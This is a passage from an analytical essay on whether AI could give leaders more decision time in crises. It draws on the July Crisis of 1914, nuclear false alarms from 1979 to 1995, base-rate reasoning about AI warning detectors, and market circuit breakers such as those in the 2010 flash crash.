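Two days later, Vienna received contradictory advice from Germany by telegraph. Bethmann urged it to accept mediation. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German General Staff, urged Conrad to mobilize against Russia at once and promised that Germany would too. Faster communication made this worse because it let the general undercut the chancellor before Vienna had decided. An AI system that relayed both messages instantly would have had the same effect, unless somebody had settled beforehand who spoke for Germany.

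Leaders also received distorted accounts of what the other side had said. *Asymmetrical Perceptions of Power in Crises* (Winter, 2003) compares British and German newspapers and diplomatic documents from 1914. People on each side exaggerated themes of power and domination when they reported the other side's statements, and toned these themes down when they reported their own side's. Winter found no such pattern in American and Soviet newspapers during the Cuban missile crisis. Software seems well suited to catching this kind of error, since it could compare each paraphrase with the original and flag the differences. But a language model trained on the same newspapers might reproduce the slant.

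### Four false beliefs

Early in July, Sir Arthur Nicolson, the most senior official at the British Foreign Office, doubted that Austria-Hungary would do anything serious and expected the crisis to "blow over". Vienna was already preparing its ultimatum. Spies or intercepted telegrams could in principle have revealed this soon after 6 July, when Germany confirmed its support. That would have given London up to 17 extra days, far more than it could have saved in the last week.

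But London might not have used them. Grey was worried by early July but did little before 23 July. He had helped to contain the Balkan Wars of 1912–13 through a conference of ambassadors, and he seems to have expected the same method to work again. He took Russian mobilization as a natural response to Austro-Hungarian threats and did not try hard to prevent it. A planning tool that made him consider what would happen if Germany refused a conference might have helped more than earlier warning.

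A second false belief was Berlin's hope that Britain would stay neutral. On 29 July Grey warned the German ambassador that if Germany and France became involved, Britain might have to decide very quickly whether to intervene. When the Kaiser read a report of the warning, he wrote that a net had suddenly fallen over Germany's head.

Germany could not have learned from better intelligence whether Britain would fight, because the British cabinet was still divided. As late as 1 August, it refused to let Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, call up the fleet reserves, though he did so anyway. A forecasting tool might still have estimated that an invasion of Belgium would probably bring Britain into the war, and this forecast would have been most useful before Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary. But German planners did not expect Britain's small army to make much difference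 in a short war, so even a correct forecast might not have changed their minds.

Certainty about Britain's intentions would not have guaranteed peace either. Goertz and Levy recount the historian Niall Ferguson's argument that Britain should have stayed neutral and let Germany win a limited war on the continent. If German leaders had known that this was British policy, they would have had one less reason to hold back.

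Berlin made a related mistake on 1 August that faster verification could have fixed. The German ambassador in London reported that Britain might stay neutral if Germany did not attack France, so the Kaiser wanted to send the whole army east. Late that evening, King George V telegraphed that there must have been a misunderstanding. A quicker check would have saved about six hours, but it would also have removed the Kaiser's reason for restraint sooner, ending his attempt to call off the attack on France.

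Software could much more plausibly have helped with the mistakes in St Petersburg. On 24 July the Russian ministers agreed in principle to mobilize four military districts against Austria-Hungary, apparently without understanding that the army had no workable plan for this. When the tsar approved their resolutions the next day, he added the Baltic fleet to the list in his own hand. None of his ministers pointed out that mobilizing it would be a hostile act toward Germany. The Kaiser soon worried that Russian torpedo boats on a practice cruise in the Baltic could close the straits at its entrance within sixteen hours.

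The Russian government had all the information it needed to catch both errors. A system that compared draft orders with the existing war plans, and listed how each neighbor might interpret the orders, could have caught them in minutes. It is harder to say what the ministers would have done next. They might have relied on diplomacy for longer, or ordered general mobilization on 25 July instead of 30 July.

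The fourth false belief, held by many leaders, was that armies gained a great advantage by attacking first. The political scientist Van Evera (1984) called this the "cult of the offensive" and argued that it helped to cause the war. In the west, the armies were soon stuck in trenches for most of the next four years. If leaders had foreseen this, waiting a week would have looked much safer.

Simulations could have tested the belief, but only if somebody had run them years earlier. They would also have needed assumptions about how infantry performed against machine guns, and the officers who would have supplied those assumptions believed in attacking. European observers had watched infantry attack machine guns in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5, and many concluded that determined infantry could still win.

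### Choices that leaders made knowingly

Leaders made some of the gravest decisions knowing the risk, with no false belief that more time could have corrected. Holsti cites an earlier study of the 1914 documents in which German leaders appeared fully aware that they could not win a war on two fronts. Admiral Tirpitz, who had built up the German navy, later wrote that the government had been convinced from the start that it would lose.

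Some officials also deliberately cut the time their monarchs had to reconsider. After helping to persuade the tsar to order general mobilization on 30 July, the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, told the army's chief of staff to give his orders, smash his telephone and disappear for the rest of the day, so that the tsar could not change his mind again. In Vienna, Conrad ordered general mobilization a day ahead of schedule for much the same reason.

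A leader in 1914 still had time to stop an order, as the tsar did on 29 July, but automated systems that respond to one another within seconds would leave leaders no time to do so.

Paul's distinction between two kinds of time pressure helps explain why leaders with weeks to deliberate might still choose war. Immediate pressure comes at the height of a crisis, when leaders think they have to respond before a deadline. Intermediate pressure comes from a belief that a military opportunity will soon disappear, and can last up to three years. In 1990, for example, President George H. W. Bush rejected General Colin Powell's plan to contain Iraq over a year or two because he did not think there was time politically.

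Conrad felt this second kind of pressure in 1914. He believed that Austria-Hungary would have won easily in 1908–9 and had good chances in 1912–13, but that war was now a gamble. German planners feared that new Russian railways would wipe out their lead in mobilization within a few years. This was a commitment problem of the kind Fearon describes. More time in July or better intelligence would not have removed it, because the Russian program was real.

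### Gavin's doubts about the railways

Gavin accepts that railways added to the pressure, partly because the timetables were rigid and hard to reverse, but he denies that they caused the war. Recent historians have challenged the older view that mobilization schedules trapped governments. Europe also had railways during the crises over Morocco in 1905–6 and 1911, Bosnia in 1908–9 and the Balkan Wars, none of which led to a general war. Gavin attributes the war to underlying political conflicts, such as French claims to Alsace and Lorraine and Austria-Hungary's fear of Serbian nationalism.

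The earlier crises are good evidence that railways alone did not produce war, but weaker evidence that railways made no difference, because the plans had changed. The German General Staff kept updating an alternative plan for an attack in the east until 1913 and then stopped, which is why Moltke could tell the Kaiser on 1 August 1914 that turning the army around was impossible. He said an army of a million men "cannot be improvised". Hermann von Staab, a senior railway officer, later wrote a book arguing that the army could have been turned around.

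If Moltke was right, planning software would have been most useful here. Railway staffs needed months to draw up a new deployment, and a modern system might do it in hours. The Kaiser would then have had a second option when he asked for it, and the tsar might have had a workable way to mobilize against Austria-Hungary alone. But a flexible plan has its own danger, because leaders may order a small mobilization more readily if they think they can control it.

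Gavin, writing about cyber weapons, judged the railway comparison an imperfect fit at best. Some of the differences he lists also apply to AI. Software can change overnight, so military AI is less rigid than a railway timetable, but it is also harder for a rival to observe. In 1914, a government could at least tell whether its neighbor was mobilizing.

Gavin also observes that railways moved soldiers faster, but governments did not get better at gathering information, sharing it or deliberating. Allies often did not know each other's plans, and ministers did not always know what their own generals intended. This favors the optimists, because AI could help governments gather information, share it and deliberate faster. But Gavin doubts that faster information is enough. He thinks Europe lacked institutions where rivals could talk, allies could align their plans and civilians could consult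 soldiers, and that such institutions might have stopped the crisis from escalating.

### Accident or intention

Accounts of the war's origins differ over how far leaders meant to start it. In accounts of inadvertent war, governments that would have preferred peace went to war because they feared one another's mobilizations. Van Evera's argument about the offensive can support this view. In *"Military Doomsday Machine"?*, Herwig argues instead that small groups of men in each capital deliberately chose war as a move in a competition they thought they understood. On his account, the system worked as intended, though nobody expected the consequences. The sociologist Theodore Abel, whom Holsti cites as a critic of views like his own, claimed in 1941 that leaders decide on war by careful calculation long before the fighting starts.

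If the war was inadvertent, extra time would have been very valuable. Late on 30 July, Bethmann sent an instruction to press Vienna again to accept mediation, then suspended it about two hours later. The General Staff had told him that the military preparations of Germany's neighbors, especially in the east, would force a quick decision. If better surveillance had shown him how slowly the Russian army was assembling, he might have let the instruction stand.

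If the war was deliberate, leaders would have used extra time to prepare for it. Vienna spent most of July this way, keeping its intentions secret while it drafted the ultimatum and waited for the right moment to send it. Reliable intelligence about those intentions would still have been useful to Russia and Britain, because either could have warned Vienna before it committed itself in public. Learning what Vienna wanted earlier would have helped much more than having longer to think.

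Both accounts can be right about different decisions. Austria-Hungary meant to fight Serbia, and Germany knowingly accepted the risk of a wider war, but the Russian ministers who first agreed to a partial mobilization probably did not mean to cross Germany's threshold for war. Researchers who re-enact the crisis with language models face the same ambiguity, because a model can reproduce the moves of July 1914 without showing why the leaders made them.

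Holsti concluded that being able to wait helps only if leaders expect to gain more by waiting than by acting, and are willing to believe that their opponents see it the same way. No state in 1914 could destroy its enemy's forces in a sudden blow, so all of them could safely have waited. But in the last week of the crisis, leaders increasingly believed that their enemies could and would strike such a blow.

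Even on 31 July, Austria-Hungary's ministers agreed to consider mediation only if their campaign against Serbia continued and Russia stopped mobilizing. A few more days would have helped only if Germany had used them to threaten to abandon Austria-Hungary.

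## Nuclear false alarms and what AI verification could add

By the late 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union each feared a sudden disarming strike, which had not been possible in 1914, and each relied on a warning system that would leave its leaders only minutes to respond. The false alarms these systems raised in 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995 can help test the claim that AI would give leaders more time, because each has a known or probable cause and some record of how people found the error.

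### Two alarms from American computers

At three in the morning on 9 November 1979, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was told by telephone that the Soviet Union had launched some 250 missiles at the United States. Brzezinski knew that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, and he asked his military assistant, William Odom, to confirm the launch first. Odom called back to report 2,200 missiles. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom called again to say that other warning systems had reported no launches. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) quotes this account from a memoir by the former CIA director Robert Gates.

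On November 9, 1979, staff at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that runs missile warning, were testing computers with software that imitated a Soviet attack, and its output somehow reached the live displays. The screens showed the pattern of an all-out attack on command centers, bombers and missiles (Wright 2015, *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*). According to the Air Force history page *November 9, 1979*, the test data went out for three minutes, and NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that no attack was under way. In the meantime, ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president.

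NORAD officers later told Senator Gary Hart that they had thought almost from the start that the alarm was very probably false. If so, Brzezinski heard about the alarm before he heard that they doubted it.

The next year's alarm was more confusing. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, then more 18 seconds later. Hart and Goldwater (1980) reconstructed the events for the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, and ordered bomber crews to start their engines. The display cleared, then showed incoming land-based missiles. Later the Pentagon's command center received a separate warning.

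Within minutes, officers at all the command posts had concluded that the data were false. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the missile counts didn't fit any pattern a real attack would produce, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. NORAD tested its lines by continually sending messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and a faulty 46-cent chip had changed some of the zeros to twos. On 6 June, NORAD ran the same equipment to find the fault and set off a second alarm, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

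SAC could not wait for an explanation before protecting its bombers, because submarine-launched missiles appeared to be on the way. Hart and Goldwater considered SAC's order prudent and denied that the country had come close to nuclear war.

### Sunlight on clouds and a research rocket

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of a bunker south of Moscow that checked warnings from new Soviet satellites. The system reported one American missile, then four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think high clouds over a missile base in Montana had reflected sunlight into a satellite's infrared sensor. The sun, the base and the satellite were in line, as can happen near the equinox.

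Soviet radars alone could give leaders up to 15 minutes of warning, and the satellites were meant to extend this to about 30. The British research institute Chatham House cites an estimate of eight to 15 minutes for checking the alarm. Petrov found that readings from other satellites matched those from the first satellite. The system gave the warning its highest reliability rating, but he thought it could not technically justify that rating in those conditions. Bad weather prevented a visual check. Ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today.

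Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He reported a false alarm, though he later put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50. He may not have been the only barrier to a mistaken launch, since Forden and colleagues think the system might have sent its warnings to the General Staff automatically.

In the fourth case, the sensors detected a real rocket. On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched it from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Radar operators at Olenegorsk, in the Russian Arctic, saw what looked like a Trident missile from an American submarine. A single missile was a plausible threat because Russian planners thought an American attack might begin with one high-altitude nuclear explosion to blind their radars. Officers at the warning station soon saw that the rocket was heading toward Spitsbergen,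 away from Russia.

Norway had announced the launch in a letter on 21 December. The letter gave a launch window of almost four weeks rather than a date, and it apparently never reached the radar crews.

It is unclear who made the final judgment. President Boris Yeltsin said that he had used his "nuclear briefcase", which linked him to his commanders. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, told Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) that the alarm probably never got that far, and that officials may well have staged the briefcase scene the next day. He rated the danger at three out of ten. Russia has never officially disclosed the details, as PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* points out, so any exact count of the minutes available would be a guess.

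### What AI does now and what it might do

By 1980, American satellites were already automatically comparing the infrared pattern of motor heat from each suspected launch with those of earlier Soviet missiles. Mishra and Reiner (2025) report in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that missile-warning systems now use rule-based AI, which follows rules written by programmers, to identify launches and trajectories before people validate them.

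Software that combines data from different sources is also in use. NORAD's Pathfinder program merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors, and Mishra and Reiner report that it has helped operators assess threats faster. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a summary of an expert workshop, says that the United States uses rule-based AI to combine early-warning data. It adds that the country is probably exploring machine learning, in which software learns patterns from examples.

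Other tools are further from use. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the defense company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to reject false missile tracks. Such software might catch errors like the one in October 1979, when an American radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile. In September 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for a system that would find connections between satellite, radar and intelligence data. Agahi also discusses proposals for AI that would compare infrared signatures with a library of past launches, and for AI that would look for odd readings to reveal a faulty sensor.

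These methods fit some of the four alarms better than others. In 1979 and 1980 the sensors worked properly, and the false missiles entered the system downstream of them. Better missile recognition would have helped only if the software had also compared the displays with the sensor data. In 1983 the problem was recognition. In 1995 the operators needed to know whose rocket they had detected and where it was going.

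### Why an accurate detector's alarm is probably false

Hart and Goldwater reported that American officers held 78 conferences in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980 to assess possible threats to North America, or about 100 a year. In those 18 months, only four alarms led to the next stage, a threat assessment conference with more senior officers, and none of the four was an attack.

Suppose, then, that there are 100 suspicious events a year, and that a real attack comes once in a thousand years. The second number is invented, since nobody knows the true one. It means that one event in 100,000 is an attack. Suppose also that an AI detector raises the alarm for 99% of real attacks and for only 0.1% of harmless events. If *p* is the share of events that are attacks, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is real is

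*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*) = 0.0000099 / (0.0000099 + 0.001) ≈ 1%.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Among 100,000 events, the detector would almost certainly catch the one attack, but it would raise about 100 false alarms. A crew that saw an alarm would be right to think it 99% likely to be false, even though the detector is wrong about only one harmless event in a thousand.

Cutting the detector's false-alarm rate tenfold, to 0.01%, would raise the chance that an alarm is real to only 9%. Adding a second sensor would help much more. If both sensors have the original error rates and fail for unrelated reasons, the second will wrongly confirm only one in a thousand of the first's false alarms. When both report an attack, the chance that it is real rises to 91%.

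The American warning system works on this principle. A reflection that sets off a satellite's heat sensor should not set off a radar, which detects the missile itself. The radar can also help rule out an attack. If the first alarm has a 1% chance of being real and the radar should detect 99% of attacks, then detecting nothing lowers that chance to about 0.01%. But a lack of radar detections means little until the missiles should have come into range.

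### How merging sensors can waste the second one

The 91% depends on the two sensors failing independently. Suppose instead that some of the first sensor's false alarms have a cause that also triggers the second, such as a fault in shared software. The table shows the effect per 100,000 suspicious events, with the other numbers unchanged.

| Share of false alarms with a common cause | Attacks that both report | False alarms that both report | Chance that a joint alarm is real |
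|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.1 | 91% |
| 1% | 0.98 | 1.1 | 47% |
| 5% | 0.98 | 5.1 | 16% |
| 20% | 0.98 | 20.1 | 5% |

A common cause behind one false alarm in twenty is enough to destroy most of the benefit.

Feeding satellite and radar data into one AI model can create a shared source of error, because a flaw in the model can affect how it interprets both sensors. If it learned from simulations that always paired a heat signature with a radar track, it might treat a strong heat signal as nearly conclusive even when radar shows nothing. Its users might also see only one number, with no sign that the sensors disagreed. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) argues more generally that people who don't know how an AI system reached its conclusion cannot be certain that it is right.

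The June 1980 alarm shows that a merged display could hide disagreement between data sources. SAC received some data directly from the sensors and some through NORAD's computers, and the false missiles appeared only in the data from NORAD. With a single combined picture, SAC's officers would have lost their best clue that the alarm was false. Before the alarm, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers at any indication of an attack. Afterward, SAC told him to compare the two feeds first, under most conditions.

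A good argument for merging is that a model that sees all the data can notice an attack that leaves only faint traces in each sensor, which separate detectors might each dismiss. Designers could keep most of this advantage by running a separate detector for each sensor alongside the combined model and showing the crew all the results. Someone would then have to spend time deciding what to do when the results conflicted.

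AI also can't replace a missing second sensor. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) describes radars and satellites as the two main parts of Russia's warning system. The *Blog archive* of Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces lists a March 2025 post saying that the country seemed to be down to three warning satellites. A post that December described them as "not in good shape", though one from January 2026 said they might not be dead yet. If the satellites fail, Russian officers would have only radar evidence, even with better software for reading it.

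### Missing examples, deception and politics

A familiar objection is that there are no real attacks to learn from, and the calculation depends just as much on the false-alarm rate, which is also hard to measure. With 100 suspicious events a year, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would raise one false alarm a decade on average. A detector with twice that rate would still have about one chance in seven of going a decade without any. A crew could therefore learn little from years of good service about which detector it had. Engineers can test detectors on simulated events, but the simulations include only the hazards someone has thought of.

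The Soviet designers chose a viewing angle that was supposed to keep reflected sunlight out of the sensor, but that angle let clouds reflect sunlight into it. Forden and colleagues report that Russia later improved its filters and built a large database of natural phenomena. A model trained on this database might well recognize the 1983 reflection today, though perhaps not the next unfamiliar one. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the US congressional auditor GAO, took a similar view of radar errors, concluding that no system could cover all exceptions.

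An adversary can also deliberately look for cases that a model gets wrong. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* warns that attackers could corrupt a model's training data or craft inputs that distort its warnings. They might want to cause a false alarm or make the model dismiss a real attack. The risk of dismissing a real attack grows as designers teach software to reject more false tracks. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers who handled the June 1980 alarm well could have coped with a real attack that began with the same stray data.

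Some of the most important evidence comes from outside the signal. In March 1980, American sensors detected four missiles from a Soviet submarine exercise, and the projected path of one seemed to include the United States. The missiles were real, so even a perfect missile detector would have raised the alarm. Petrov's argument about the five missiles also relied on a judgment about American strategy. Chatham House notes that programmers could write the number of missiles into the software, but doubts that they could foresee every situation. A rule that a few missiles mean a false alarm would have been dangerous in 1995 if the rocket had been a weapon for blinding radars.

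Politics also changes the odds that a suspicious event is an attack. Suppose those odds are one in 1,000 in a severe crisis, rather than one in 100,000. The chance that a single detector's alarm is real then rises from 1% to 50%, with no change in the detector or the signal. But a frightened government may greatly overestimate those odds. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union ran an intelligence program called Operation RYaN to look for signs of an American first strike. Chatham House describes its reports as often inflated, and says they increased the demand for more. A model that took its political context from such reports would assign a higher probability to an attack when a mistake was most dangerous.

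### Whether AI would have saved time in each case

No president had to make a decision in the two American alarms, so AI could not, strictly speaking, have added to decision time. It could have changed how soon officers dismissed each alarm, and how many minutes the president would have had left if they had not dismissed it.

AI verification would have added little in June 1980, because the officers recognized the error within minutes. Ordinary software could have stopped the alarm before it left NORAD. The command's remedies, none of which needed AI, were programs that checked outgoing messages against the original data, a screen showing what it was sending to the other command posts, and a different format for test messages.

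AI might have saved more time in 1979, depending on where engineers had connected it. A program that compared the displays with the satellites and radars could have exposed the simulation in seconds instead of eight minutes. But a model that looked only at the displayed data would probably have confirmed the attack, because the simulation was designed to resemble one. Odom might then have told Brzezinski on his second call that the attack was confirmed. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the alarm but was refused for lack of funds. Afterward, it built an off-site test center for $16 million, which removed the cause of the false alarm.

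In the 1983 false alarm, AI of the kind now in development would more likely have shortened the time to decide than lengthened it. The satellites had entered service only the year before, so a model would have had few examples of unusual reflections to learn from, and it might have presented the same false warning more persuasively. Petrov had spent weeks debugging the main computer and knew how unreliable it was. An officer more prone to automation bias might have passed the warning on at once, leaving the General Staff less time to find the error. To fix the problem, the Soviet Union added a satellite that watched the same missile fields from a different angle. With that second view, software could have compared the two images and rejected the alarm quickly.

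In 1995, AI could have helped the operators somewhat by projecting the rocket's path. Matching the radar track to Norway's letter would have helped more, and a simple database could have done that if it had contained the letter. Chatham House notes that Russia and Norway still have no dedicated system for notifying each other of launches.

These cases may understate how useful AI would be, because people caught the error every time. Less than four weeks before Petrov's alarm, Soviet air defense had failed to correct one. Its radar operators were tracking an American reconnaissance plane near Kamchatka when a Korean airliner that had strayed off course crossed its path. They lost the reconnaissance plane and mistook the airliner for it. A Soviet pilot reported the airliner's flashing lights but was then ordered to fire, and all 269 people on board died. Software that kept the two radar tracks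 apart might have prevented the shootdown.

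## Interactions at machine speed: evidence from automated markets

In a machine-speed interaction, automated systems respond to one another faster than people can follow or stop them. Financial markets are a good place to study this because exchanges record who traded what and when.

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| July Crisis, from Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Britain's entry | 12 days |
| Flight of a missile from Russia to the United States | About 30 minutes |
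| Flash crash of 6 May 2010, from the start of a large sale to the pause | 13 minutes |
| The pause | 5 seconds |
| A single price move that fast trading programs speed up | A few milliseconds |

The 2010 fall in prices lasted almost half as long as a missile's flight, so people had time to notice it, but they could not have followed its individual steps.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

That September, two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint staff report on the crash. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the report's timeline and adds its own analysis of the trading records.

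The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At 2:32 p.m., with investors already nervous, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in shares it owned. The program was set to target sales equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the contracts ran out.

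High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. Other traders bought E-mini contracts and sold the matching shares, which spread the selling to the stock market.

The high-frequency traders soon began to sell too. When their programs detected that the price was about to drop, they sold to the last buyers at the old price before slower traders could. This made prices more volatile, and the programs traded even faster. Volume per minute rose to nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. The fund's program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, so a rise in volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 80,000 would raise its target from 900 to 7,200.

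The crash came from the way the programs' rules combined. Each rule made some sense on its own, and no one had planned the result. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it.

By 2:45:28 the E-mini had fallen 5.1%, and buy orders had dropped to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. Software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

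The stock market did not pause, because its circuit breaker, a rule that halts all trading after a large fall, required a 10% drop in the Dow Jones index, which fell only about 9%. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels, with some shares selling for one cent.

CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, argued that this contrast shows the value of its pause. CME had an interest in saying so, though the official timeline also shows the E-mini steadying as soon as trading resumed. But a large fund that tracks the same index recovered soon afterward without a pause of its own. Either the pause in futures trading helped calm trading in the fund, or buyers were about to return anyway.

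Five seconds is too short for anyone to reconsider a position worth billions, so if the pause did help, it worked in some other way. Kirilenko and colleagues argue that a short pause and an orderly reopening make traders bring their offers together instead of racing to trade ahead of one another. An advisory committee set up after the crash also thought the pause had worked, but warned that five seconds might be too short after major news (*FOW's US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*). A few seconds might likewise be enough to interrupt two automated air defenses reacting to each other, but leaders deciding whether they were at war would need minutes or hours.

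### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced a circuit breaker at the start of 2016, after a sharp fall in its stock market the year before. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the main index moved 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%.

On 4 January, the first trading day, the market reached the 5% limit at about 1:13 p.m., according to the CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016). After trading resumed, it fell to the 7% limit and closed. On 7 January it reached both limits within half an hour of opening. DW's *China shares trade suspended* (2016) reports that the exchanges were open for less than 15 minutes that day. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

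A spokesman for the regulator said the breaker was not the main reason for the slump, but had done more harm than good (Reuters, *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout*, 2016). Investors were worried about China's growth, and prices would probably have fallen even without the breaker. Analysts told Reuters the limits were too low and too close together. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, find that the halts delayed the market's adjustment to new information and contributed to volatility and speculation.

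### Whether traders rush to act before a halt

Economists suspect that as prices approach a limit, traders who fear getting stuck sell while they can, and their selling pushes prices to the limit. They call this the magnet effect. Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, showed in theory that a halt could increase price swings by making people trade earlier.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues reach a similar result in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), using a model in which investors can't adjust their holdings during a halt. This makes shares riskier to hold, so some investors want to sell before a halt, and the price has to drop to attract buyers. They checked this against E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. According to MIT Sloan, price swings and trading both increased as the market neared a limit, and the swings grew faster the closer it came. But markets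 tend to become more volatile in a steep fall even without a circuit breaker, so it is hard to tell how much of this the limit caused.

*Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) models investors who sell early to get ahead of others who may need to sell later. If no wave of selling follows, the early sellers have accepted a low price for nothing. A tight circuit breaker can reduce this loss because it stops trading before the price has fallen far. When a later wave is possible but unlikely, a breaker that is too tight can therefore encourage the rush it was meant to prevent. When a wave is fairly likely, a tight breaker is the better choice in the model.

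Other evidence points the other way. American circuit breakers halted the whole stock market four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021), by the exchanges and their industry advisers, found no sign of a magnet effect at the 7% and 13% limits. The index fell 6.07% on 11 March and 12.18% on 16 March, and both times it turned back before reaching the next limit. WFE, the exchanges' trade association, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The exchanges were judging their own rule, however, and in a sense so was WFE. Chen thinks the market was working properly that month and would probably have been fine without the halts.

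*The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) also provides contrary evidence. It examined limits on individual stocks from 2000 to 2011 and found that trading calmed down as prices approached them, especially when prices were falling. Investors may have been less afraid of getting stuck because a limit on one stock left them free to sell others. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) reports no consensus on whether limits attract trading or cool it.

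The design of the trading halts may explain some of the disagreement. The American circuit breaker's only other use, in October 1997, looked much like China's failure.

| Halts | First limit | Second limit | Effect of second limit | After the market reopened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, October 1997 | 4.5% fall | About 7% | Closed for the day | Reached the second limit in 24 minutes |
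| China, January 2016 | 5% | 7% | Closed for the day | Reached the second limit on both days |
| United States, March 2020 | 7% fall | 13% | 15-minute halt | Never reached the second limit |

In 1997 and 2016, a second limit was just below the first, and reaching it would stop trading until the next day, so traders had a strong reason to sell as soon as the market reopened. In 2020, the next limit was much further away and would have stopped trading for only 15 minutes. But even without a rush to sell, a falling market is more likely to reach a limit 2 percentage points away than one 6 points away. The MWCB Working Group drew no conclusion about the 20% limit, which would close the market for the day, because the market has never come near it under the current rules.

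### How states might act before an expected pause

Suppose two rivals have agreed that if their forces clash, all units will hold their positions for 24 hours while the leaders talk. A government that expects the pause to begin soon may want to seize a bridge or move its missile launchers beforehand, because its units will then have to stay where they are for a day. It may also fear that its rival is thinking the same way.

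In 1914, Austria-Hungary made a similar move when it declared war early to prevent mediation, which would have been a kind of pause.

Whether a pause encourages a rush depends on when it takes hold. In the earlier game with partly vulnerable forces, a state needed to be 60% confident that its rival would wait before waiting was the better choice. If the pause begins too late to stop a surprise move and then protects what the attacker has gained, the payoff for rushing alone might rise from 8 to 9, and the payoff for the state that waited might fall from 0 to −2. The confidence needed to wait becomes

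5 / (1 + 5) = 83%.

A pause that begins before a rush can achieve much has the opposite effect. If rushing alone pays only 5, and the state that waited gets 2, the confidence needed is

1 / (5 + 1) = 17%.

These payoffs are invented, like the earlier ones, but they show why an agreement to pause could make a crisis either safer or more dangerous. They also suggest that starting the pause as early as possible could be a problem because, as in the model of Bongaerts and colleagues, a government might be more willing to risk a small attack if it trusted the pause to stop the fighting before it lost much.

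A pause may also move the contest elsewhere. In Subrahmanyam's theory, traders who expect a halt shift from the main market to a smaller one, where price swings then grow. Similarly, an agreement that covered missiles and aircraft but not cyberattacks could make cyberattacks more tempting, and an attack on a rival's command network might end the pause.

### What an exchange can do that rival states cannot

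An exchange can halt every trader in its market, including those who would profit by continuing. In March 2020 the American exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 stocks and other securities at once. They halted trading when a public index hit a set level, and its publisher recalculated the index every second, so nobody could dispute whether it had reached that level. Options exchanges later canceled about 5,000 trades that had gone through after the halts began.

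Rival militaries have no such safeguards. No authority can stop both sides, and a state that keeps fighting while its enemy pauses may win ground or destroy weapons. The two sides may also disagree about whether a clash has crossed the threshold, since each has its own sensors and its own reasons to blame the other. Nobody can undo a missile strike or the deaths it causes, whereas prices in May 2010 were back near their earlier level within 36 minutes of the start of the crash.

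The exchanges had trouble halting trading at the same time. On each of the four days in March 2020, the New York Stock Exchange opened a conference call with other exchanges and regulators before the market reached the limit. The Chicago exchange still took about a minute to halt its futures by hand after it heard the announcement, and traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in that time. A hotline between two governments would probably be slower, and the people on it would probably trust each other less.

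Regulators have also had far more practice than rival states could expect. They changed the American limits after the halt of 1997 and again after the crash of 2010, and the exchanges test the system four times a year. Two governments might not discover that they had set their threshold badly until the crisis it was meant for.

The market evidence supports a fairly narrow claim about war, that automated systems can set off a cascade none of their owners intended and that a very short interruption may stop it. We can't infer from this evidence how often military systems would do the same. Trading programs react to one another every day, usually without a crash, but their faults also have far more chances to show up in ordinary use than faults in weapons do.

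### Pauses that a state can build alone

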